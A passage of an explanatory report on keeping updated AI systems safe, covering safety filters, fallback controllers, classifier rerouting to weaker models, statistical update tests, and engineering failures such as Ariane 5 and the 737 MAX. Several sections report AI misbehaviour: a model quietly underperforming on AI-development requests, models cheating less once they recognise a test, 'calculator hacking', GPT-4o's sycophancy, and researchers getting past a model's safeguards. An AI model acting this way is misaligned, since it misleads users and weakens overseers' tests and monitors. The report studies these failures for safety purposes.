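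Real filters usually block some safe actions. If a car's fallback controller can only brake, the monitor takes control while swerving might still have avoided the obstacle. Training then leads towards the best policy the filter permits, which may be much worse than the best safe policy. For example, a filter that never let the car exceed walking pace would be safe but would make the car useless on most roads.

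Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or drive quickly around a circle without hitting obstacles or walls. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action. Because the car is safe once it has stopped, the filter could confirm that the manoeuvre would end safely. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each task. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and it reduced violations without eliminating them. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. The simulating filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably because the car spent less time on manoeuvres that end at a wall.

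This answers the objection about performance but not the one about hidden loss of safe behaviour, because the theorem requires the same filter to stay in place after training. A policy that brakes for an obstacle earns the same reward as one that keeps accelerating and leaves the filter to brake at the same moment. Training therefore does not favour the first policy, even though the second would crash without the filter.

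Adding a filter after training can cause problems too. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone along a set path that in places lay outside its permitted area. A policy trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was active. This mismatch can cause chattering, where the policy repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them. Training with the filter, and with a penalty that grew with the size of each correction, made the flight smoother and more accurate.

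Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that such a policy may perform badly without the filter, since they intend to keep it on. Developers who update a policy behind a filter therefore have good reason to train with the filter they will use, penalise corrections, and test the result with and without it. The drone's guarantee also depends on a limit on how far its real motion can differ from the model's prediction, and the researchers had to estimate that limit by experiment.

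### Evidence from real aircraft

The best evidence that a fallback can rescue a system in real emergencies comes from aircraft with human pilots. In 2014, the US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, developed with NASA and Lockheed Martin, in its F-16s. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If it is almost too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb, and then returns control to the pilot.

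In simplex terms, the pilot is the advanced controller. The system doesn't need to determine why the aircraft is heading for the ground. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a trainee lost consciousness in a hard turn. By the early 2020s, it was officially credited with saving more than ten pilots.

These are real emergencies in which the main controller had failed, which simulations can only imitate. However, the count of rescues omits the times the system should have acted but did not, so it does not give a failure rate. The system also protects only against hitting the ground, and it depends on an accurate terrain map and an accurate model of the aircraft's climb, just as the car example depends on an accurate braking figure.

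Learned policies have also flown a real fighter, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. Learned agents began flying it in December 2022 under a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023, one of them flew a practice dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time but did not have to during the dogfights.

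The X-62A flights are a rare example of developers repeatedly changing a learned policy between flights of a real aircraft with a fallback available. The fallback was a trained human pilot, though, and nobody had proved which states a pilot could recover from. There were also only 21 flights. Even if none had needed a takeover, they would rule out only takeover rates above about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. That calculation treats all the flights as tests of a single policy, but the policy kept changing, so they are even weaker evidence about the next version.

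## What can serve as a fallback for a language model

The proof behind simplex switching requires a state the monitor can measure, a model of what happens next, a fallback that is safe from every state where the monitor may call it, and enough time to switch. A car approaching an obstacle can have all four. With a language model, there is usually enough time to switch and the monitor can measure part of the state, but no fallback is safe from every state. The missing fallback matters most when the model works as an agent, running commands on real systems.

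### State, prediction and time

A language model's state is easy to record because it consists of the weights and the text so far. But whether an answer is dangerous often depends on facts outside the text. A request to find weaknesses in a program can read the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it.

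An agent's task also involves files, databases and other people's accounts, which the agent sees only through the commands it runs. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem in robots. In open-world settings, what a system observes often only partly matches the concepts it reasons with, and better perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty.

Prediction is difficult for the same reason. No equation predicts what a reader will do with an answer. The effects of an agent's commands are sometimes easier to predict. Running a delete command on a test copy of a database shows which rows it would remove, but it doesn't show that a supplier's billing software reads those rows every night.

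Time is the easiest requirement to meet because a conversation, unlike a moving car, can wait for a check to finish. OpenAI delays some requests to its GPT-5.6 models for an additional automated check and withholds the response if it fails. Services that show an answer word by word lose part of this advantage because a classifier may stop the answer after the user has read the beginning. An agent can also pause before each command, but circumstances can change while it waits, for example as customers keep placing orders.

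### A half-finished database move

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies 1,000 records at a time and deletes each batch from the old database before starting the next. After 60 batches, it reads a support message in which a customer has pasted attack code, and a classifier stops the agent. The website still uses the old database, so 60,000 customers can no longer log in.

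Current models can be interrupted in this way. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Refusing to continue usually does little harm when a model is only answering a question, but here it keeps 60,000 people locked out. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refusal ends the turn and the session goes idle, according to *Handle streaming refusals*.

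Undoing the work would mean copying the 60,000 records back. But the new database has already emailed those customers a link to set a new password, and some have used it. Restoring the old records would discard their new passwords, and nobody can unsend the emails. Undoing work is safe only if every step can be reversed exactly and nobody has acted on the results.

An older model could take over, but it may lack information about what the first one was doing. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier stops a model partway through a streamed response, the second model receives the text written so far, but not the reasoning or any command the first model was preparing. If the first model had found 300 duplicate records, and its plan to merge them at the end existed only in its reasoning, the older, weaker model would have to find the duplicates again in a more confusing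 situation than the first model faced.

Asking a person is a safe fallback only in states where waiting is safe, because getting an answer takes time. If the agent stops at 2 a.m. and the database engineer starts work at 9, customers are locked out for seven hours.

The shop can avoid most of these problems by changing the task. It can deny the agent permission to delete anything, turn off the new database's emails, and keep the website on the old database until a complete copy has passed a check. The agent can then stop safely at any moment before the changeover. This gives it something like the car's recoverable region, but only for this task and this kind of harm. Stopping would not help if the agent had already copied the customers' details to a public server. After the changeover, the old database doesn't receive new orders, so returning to it soon becomes unsafe.

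### Flagged requests that a weaker model answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both use less capable models as fallbacks, mainly to stop people from misusing their strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers check traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the new model had reached its "High" threshold for cyber capability, but added the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

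Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time. Anthropic has since changed both the categories and the fallbacks. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar rules that the company has added for its Opus models.

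| Model | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Suspicious cyber activity | GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Possible cyber or biological risk | A further check; the user may be able to retry on the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Biology with both good and harmful uses; some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 |
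| Claude Opus 5.5 | Higher-risk offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology with both good and harmful uses; some work on building advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 |
| All these Claude models | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | None; the request is blocked |

The companies have published few error rates. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no number. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch, but did not separate justified fallbacks from mistaken ones. It had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. In August 2026, an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mostly by allowing everyday health questions and other harmless requests.

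Missed requests are harder to count. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that they can be detected before anyone uses them at scale.

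Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted access to it because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

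### What rerouting does not promise

With rerouting, as with simplex, an update to the newer model does not change the fallback. The older model answers every request the classifier flags, so the update cannot increase the help available on those requests.

However, nobody has proved that the older model's answers are safe. Anthropic justifies using Opus 5 for biology on the grounds that a less capable model can give a malicious user less help, which limits the harm but does not rule it out. In the Amazon case, Opus 4.8, which now receives the blocked requests, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, and Anthropic regards what the researchers obtained as routine defensive work, so the example is weak evidence about more serious attacks.

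The trigger also needs to be reviewed after an update, unlike a simplex monitor's switching rule. Anthropic adjusts its classifiers to what each new model can do. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, but Opus 5.5 was more capable in biology and needed classifiers similar to Fable's. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there. Developers who underestimate the capabilities an update has added may leave the trigger too narrow.

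The fallback may not be available. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic's interface returns the original refusal. Developers who use the interface directly have to turn on fallback themselves, and the setting does not carry over to other models that an agent calls from within its tools. An honest mistake, such as deleting the wrong table, would not trigger a fallback because it belongs to none of the misuse categories. Monitors built to catch bad behaviour by agents can also miss it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026.

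Rerouting can also make an update harder for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Fallback occurred in less than 5% of ordinary sessions, but the rate was 100% on one test, ProgramBench. A score from such a test may reflect the fallback model's performance more than the new model's.

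This problem is worse if the intervention is hidden. According to Fable 5's system card, the model would limit its effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests aimed at developing advanced language models. Simon Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* describes the outcry that followed. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

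### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal is to build the components that a real guarantee would need. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call for three:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

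The world model would supply the state and predictions that language models lack. Engineers could also use it to check whether a proposed fallback is safe from a given state, instead of guessing.

ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, began a programme on these lines under Dalrymple's direction. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The programme also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

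The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI systems to use its tools. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

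Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. The programme has £59 million in backing and runs until the end of 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to help AI agents produce software, hardware designs and controllers that come with proofs, starting with cybersecurity.

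### Whether narrow domains are enough

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody has an adequate formal model of the world a general agent acts in. Even for the database move, the model would have to include customers who reset their passwords and suppliers whose software reads the records. For a general assistant, it would have to include almost anything a person might do with an answer. A correct proof based on an incomplete model can fail to rule out harm, just as the proof for a dry road did not protect the car on a wet one.

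Zheng and colleagues accept much of this objection and recommend concentrating formal verification on parts of the system whose correctness people can state and check. ARIA is also funding research into a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. Such a language could make world models easier to build, but someone would still have to decide what to include in them.

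The reply is that many valuable tasks need only a small world model. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. A firewall handles messages in known formats, and its specification can define which ones may pass. DARPA had shown a decade earlier that formal verification can make software meaningfully more secure, and ARIA hopes that AI will make verification faster and cheaper.

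The same approach would suit the database move. The agent could write a program for the move and a proof that every record will exist in at least one complete database at every moment. A small, trusted checker would check the proof before the program touched any data. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the agent can do the difficult part without anyone having to trust it. As with Black-Box Simplex, updating the agent would not weaken the guarantee.

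The specification would then need the most careful review. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs, and the programme is funding ways for people to examine them. The proof for the database move would not cover the password emails unless someone had included them in the specification. Even a firewall's fallback depends on what its owners want to protect. Blocking every message keeps attackers out, but it could stop an engineer from shutting down a faulty pump.

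## Testing each update and approving changes in advance

When nobody can prove that a whole set of changes is safe, developers can test each update and adopt it only if it does at least as well as the version it would replace. Statistical methods can limit the chance of approving a bad update, but only if the tests measure the right thing and the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, neither of which is certain with language models.

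### Adopting an update only when the data favour it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh set out a rule of this kind in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Developers choose a performance floor, often the current policy's own performance, and a tolerated probability of error, δ. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below the floor is at most δ, however its users tune its other settings. A typical procedure has four steps:

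- Split the recorded data into two parts.
- Use one part to find a promising new policy.
- Use the other part to calculate a lower bound on how much better the new policy is than the current one.
- Adopt the new policy if the bound is above zero, and otherwise keep the current one.

The split matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that scored well on that data by chance. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) calculates the bound as the average gain minus *zs*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the gains, *n* is the number of test cases, and *z* depends on the confidence required. Suppose the delivery robot's new policy scores 0.02 higher on average over 2,000 test deliveries, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At 95% confidence, *z* is 1.645 and the bound is 0.0016, which is above zero, so the owners adopt the policy. If they test ten candidates on the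 same deliveries, they have to divide the 5% risk among the ten, which raises *z* to 2.58 and lowers the bound to −0.009, so they keep the old policy.

Thomas and colleagues later extended the idea to other kinds of unwanted behaviour, in what they called Seldonian algorithms. The user specifies what must not happen and how much risk of error to accept. For example, an insulin pump must not cause dangerously low blood sugar more often than before. If no candidate passes the test, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

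The recorded data usually come from the old policy, because running an untested one could be dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each recorded episode by the policy ratio for the whole episode. Suppose the old policy takes the stairs once in 10,000 deliveries and the new one takes them half the time. All 1,000 recorded deliveries used the corridor and scored 1, while a stairs delivery would score 0. Each delivery gets a weight of about 0.5, so the new policy's estimated score is about 0.5, which is correct even though the data contain none by the stairs.

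A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight and would give a score of 1. Its estimates vary less from sample to sample, but here it hides the danger completely. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* uses it only to choose the best of the policies that count as safe. In long episodes, the ordinary weights are products of many ratios, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate and the lower bound becomes very loose.

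Many applications use approximate bounds because they require less data. The 2020 paper calls an algorithm safe when it uses exact confidence intervals but only "semi-safe" when it uses a t-test or the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) approves new driving policies by comparing a bootstrap bound with an estimate of the current policy's performance. It leaves no margin for error in that estimate, so its guarantee is weaker than the stated confidence suggests.

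### How many tests a rare failure takes

An update can introduce a rare failure even if it raises the average score. If *N* independent tests produce no failures, the formula used for SPoRt's base policy gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*N* on the failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

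A good model may not pass, because even with a true failure rate of one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million tests. Comparing two versions takes even more tests. Developers would need to test each version about 18 million times to have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled a one-in-a-million failure rate.

The tests must also be drawn independently from the situations the model will be used in. Three million rewordings of the same hundred questions are closer to a hundred independent tests than to three million.

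### A fixed error budget for many updates

If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of twenty bad updates gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer who updates a model every week could produce twenty bad updates in a few months.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk over a system's whole life. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give test number *k* an error probability of

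δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of passing an update that brings no improvement, the second 0.83% and the tenth about 0.045%. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever adopting such an update is at most 5%, even if earlier results influence later proposals. Failed tests also use up their share of the 5%.

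Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Under one of the paper's formulas, about 203,000 examples are enough for an 80% chance of approving a true gain of one percentage point on the first test, and about 454,000 are enough on the hundredth.

Developers may also want to stop a test early when the result is clear. Repeatedly checking an ordinary test until it passes raises the error rate, so Wu and colleagues offer a test based on betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets part of it on each comparison between the new version and the old. If the new version is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so developers can check the result as often as they like. At α = 5%, the new version passes when the stake reaches 20. If each win adds 20% to the stake, that takes at least 17 wins, or at least 43 on the tenth test of the budget.

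In one experiment, a program repeatedly proposed changes to its settings for solving 36 numerical problems. When it adopted any change that looked better in eight comparisons, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the error budget, none of the 2,000 runs did, but testing took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change also let no such changes through, needed fewer comparisons than the error budget, and produced slightly better settings.

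In simulations with artificial data, the budget reduced errors from 3.35–3.95% of runs to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected more of the useful changes. The case for a budget is therefore its guarantee over a long series of updates, since it had little practical advantage in these experiments over testing each update at 5%.

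Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 points on fresh samples and passed the test. The next had looked 0.4 points better during development, but in 25,000 fresh comparisons it corrected 401 of the current model's errors and made 405 new ones, so it failed the test.

If a test requires only that each update be "not much worse" than the last, small losses can add up. When each new medical model may be one percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten approvals can lower accuracy by ten points. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this effect, called bio-creep, in 2021. Developers can avoid it by requiring a real improvement each time or by comparing every version with the original. Feng and colleagues also found that a fixed budget makes approvals harder to obtain as it is used up. Developers who restart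 the budget lose the lifetime guarantee, much as replacing the reference policy removes the limit on how far the policy can move in total.

The guarantee applies to one average score, and Wu and colleagues say it does not limit rare catastrophic losses. The system must also be unable to change its own tests, the test data or the record of the budget.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) applies such a budget to coding agents that modify themselves. The language model stays frozen, but the agent may change its harness (the surrounding tools, prompts and memory) and the strategy instructions added to its prompt. In single runs on 52 programming tasks, the complete system solved 28 instead of 24 with one model and 34 instead of 29 with another. But Sengupta left the test for harness edits, which builds on the method of Wu and colleagues, out of these runs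 because it took too long. The guarantees also have not been proven to hold when an agent's changes affect the data that later tests use.

### When a model recognises a test

Every bound above assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

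Some models act differently when they recognise a test, though recognising it does not by itself make the result wrong. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it.

This can distort a comparison between two versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

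| Model | Cheated, without the line | Cheated, with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The update appears to have cut cheating by 46 percentage points with the line and by half that without it. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But running more labelled tests would only make developers more confident in the wrong figure.

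Training can also change how well a model recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared successive versions of the open model Olmo and found that this ability was present before fine-tuning and grew during supervised fine-tuning. A lower failure rate after an update may therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests.

Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models seem to have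 done badly partly because they misjudged what the test was about.

One remedy is to use real conversations as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of these simulated ones.

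They then used the simulation to predict how often new models would misbehave. Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, they compared it with conventional tests on behaviours that both covered and whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the conventional tests did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast for that model was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live service, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

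Simulated testing can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones. The chance that it does is about 10%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks.

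The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version, people seemed to like it. The tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the automated and A/B test results over their impressions.

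The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Approving each change separately therefore did not show that the combination was acceptable.

OpenAI lacked a release test that measured sycophancy directly. More data on user approval would not have helped, because if users prefer flattery, a larger sample makes a high-confidence test of approval more likely to accept a flattering model.

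The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Keeping the old version limited how long the problem lasted but could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI has since concluded that no launch should be treated as small. It has also added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B tests look good.

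### Medical devices with a change plan

A manufacturer in the United States normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, first finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

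- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
- A protocol that sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and in combination.

If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. Changes outside the plan follow the usual rules, and a plan cannot cover a new intended use. A plan for software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke might allow retraining on more scans or support for another make of scanner, but not a version that checks for tumours.

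An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software helps people without specialist training, such as nurses, to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA's rules for this type of device require a protocol for future changes. The protocol must state how large a change has to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and which measurements and pass marks apply to smaller changes.

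The FDA approves the kinds of change a plan allows and the tests each new version must pass, but it does not certify every model the plan might produce. The plan can therefore be no better than its tests. The law contains one protection against gradual decline. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA reviewed, not a later one updated under the plan.

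### The EU's rules on modified models

The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Under Article 43(4), a change is not a "substantial modification", and so needs no new conformity assessment, if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. An unplanned change counts as substantial only if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

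The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a threshold for when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, becomes a provider with legal duties of its own. If the modification uses less than one third of the computing power used to train the original model, the company does not normally become the provider of a new model.

Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to behaviour. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. Llama-3.1-8B has eight billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning a version of this model on 100 everyday examples made it give unsafe answers to most harmful requests. If each example had 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations,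 a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The rule determines who has to document a model and should not be used to test whether the model is still safe.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, comes closer to such a test. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, lets developers skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The developers must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm. The new model must also score no higher than the earlier model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developers must not know of any change that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

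The benchmark condition is based on the assumption that a less capable model is less dangerous. This is reasonable for many kinds of misuse, but it does not account for a model losing its refusals. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the Llama model's exam score fell as it lost most of its refusals. In such cases, the code depends on developers already knowing that harmless training data can have this effect.

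## How envelope-based assurance has failed

Engineers relied on checked limits long before reinforcement learning, and investigators have explained in detail how several of those limits stopped protecting people. Most of these cases involved hand-written software, not learned policies, but certified regions, KL limits, fallback controllers and update tests depend on similar assumptions and can fail in similar ways.

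### Ariane 5: software reused outside its checked range

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to navigation software that engineers had reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

The software ran on two identical units that measured the rocket's direction and movement. One function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which holds values only up to 32,767. Engineers had searched the code for conversions that might overflow and found seven variables at risk. To save computing time, they protected only four, reasoning that physical limits or a large margin would keep the other three in range. This was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times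 as fast. A fivefold increase would, for example, raise a peak value of 8,000 to 40,000, which is above the 16-bit limit.

When the number overflowed, the backup unit shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The backup did not help because its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely strike two units at once, whereas a design error affects every copy. The function that overflowed had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It ran on Ariane 4 so that a launch could resume quickly after a late pause in the countdown, which had happened once, in 1989.

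The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for its inertial reference units, so nobody tested the units on that trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units. After the accident, engineers ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

Limiting changes to the software would not have prevented this, because the rocket changed and the software hardly did. The delivery robot could fail the same way in a new building, even with exactly the weights its owners certified and zero KL divergence from the base policy. Approving a long training run because its first steps looked harmless is a similar mistake, since later steps can change weights that matter for safety. Redundancy did not help either, because both units had the same flaw. The algorithm by Kalai and colleagues, which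 compares several models before accepting an answer, likewise protects against a flaw in some of the models but not one they all share.

### The 737 MAX: a system given more power after its safety analysis

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down automatically when it pitched up too steeply. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The early design worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments on the expanded system.

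The analysis also treated the pilots as the fallback. Certification rules class some failures as catastrophic if pilots need at least 10 seconds to counter them, and require aircraft to have specific safeguards in those cases. Boeing decided that pilots would counter a faulty MCAS within four seconds, which helped put the failure in a less severe class. One of its test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in an early simulator trial, but Boeing did not tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about those trials.

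In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two Boeing 737 MAX flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). The pilots faced many alarms at once, and their manual did not mention MCAS. The FAA estimated that without changes to MCAS, the fleet could have had more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years, according to Good Morning America.

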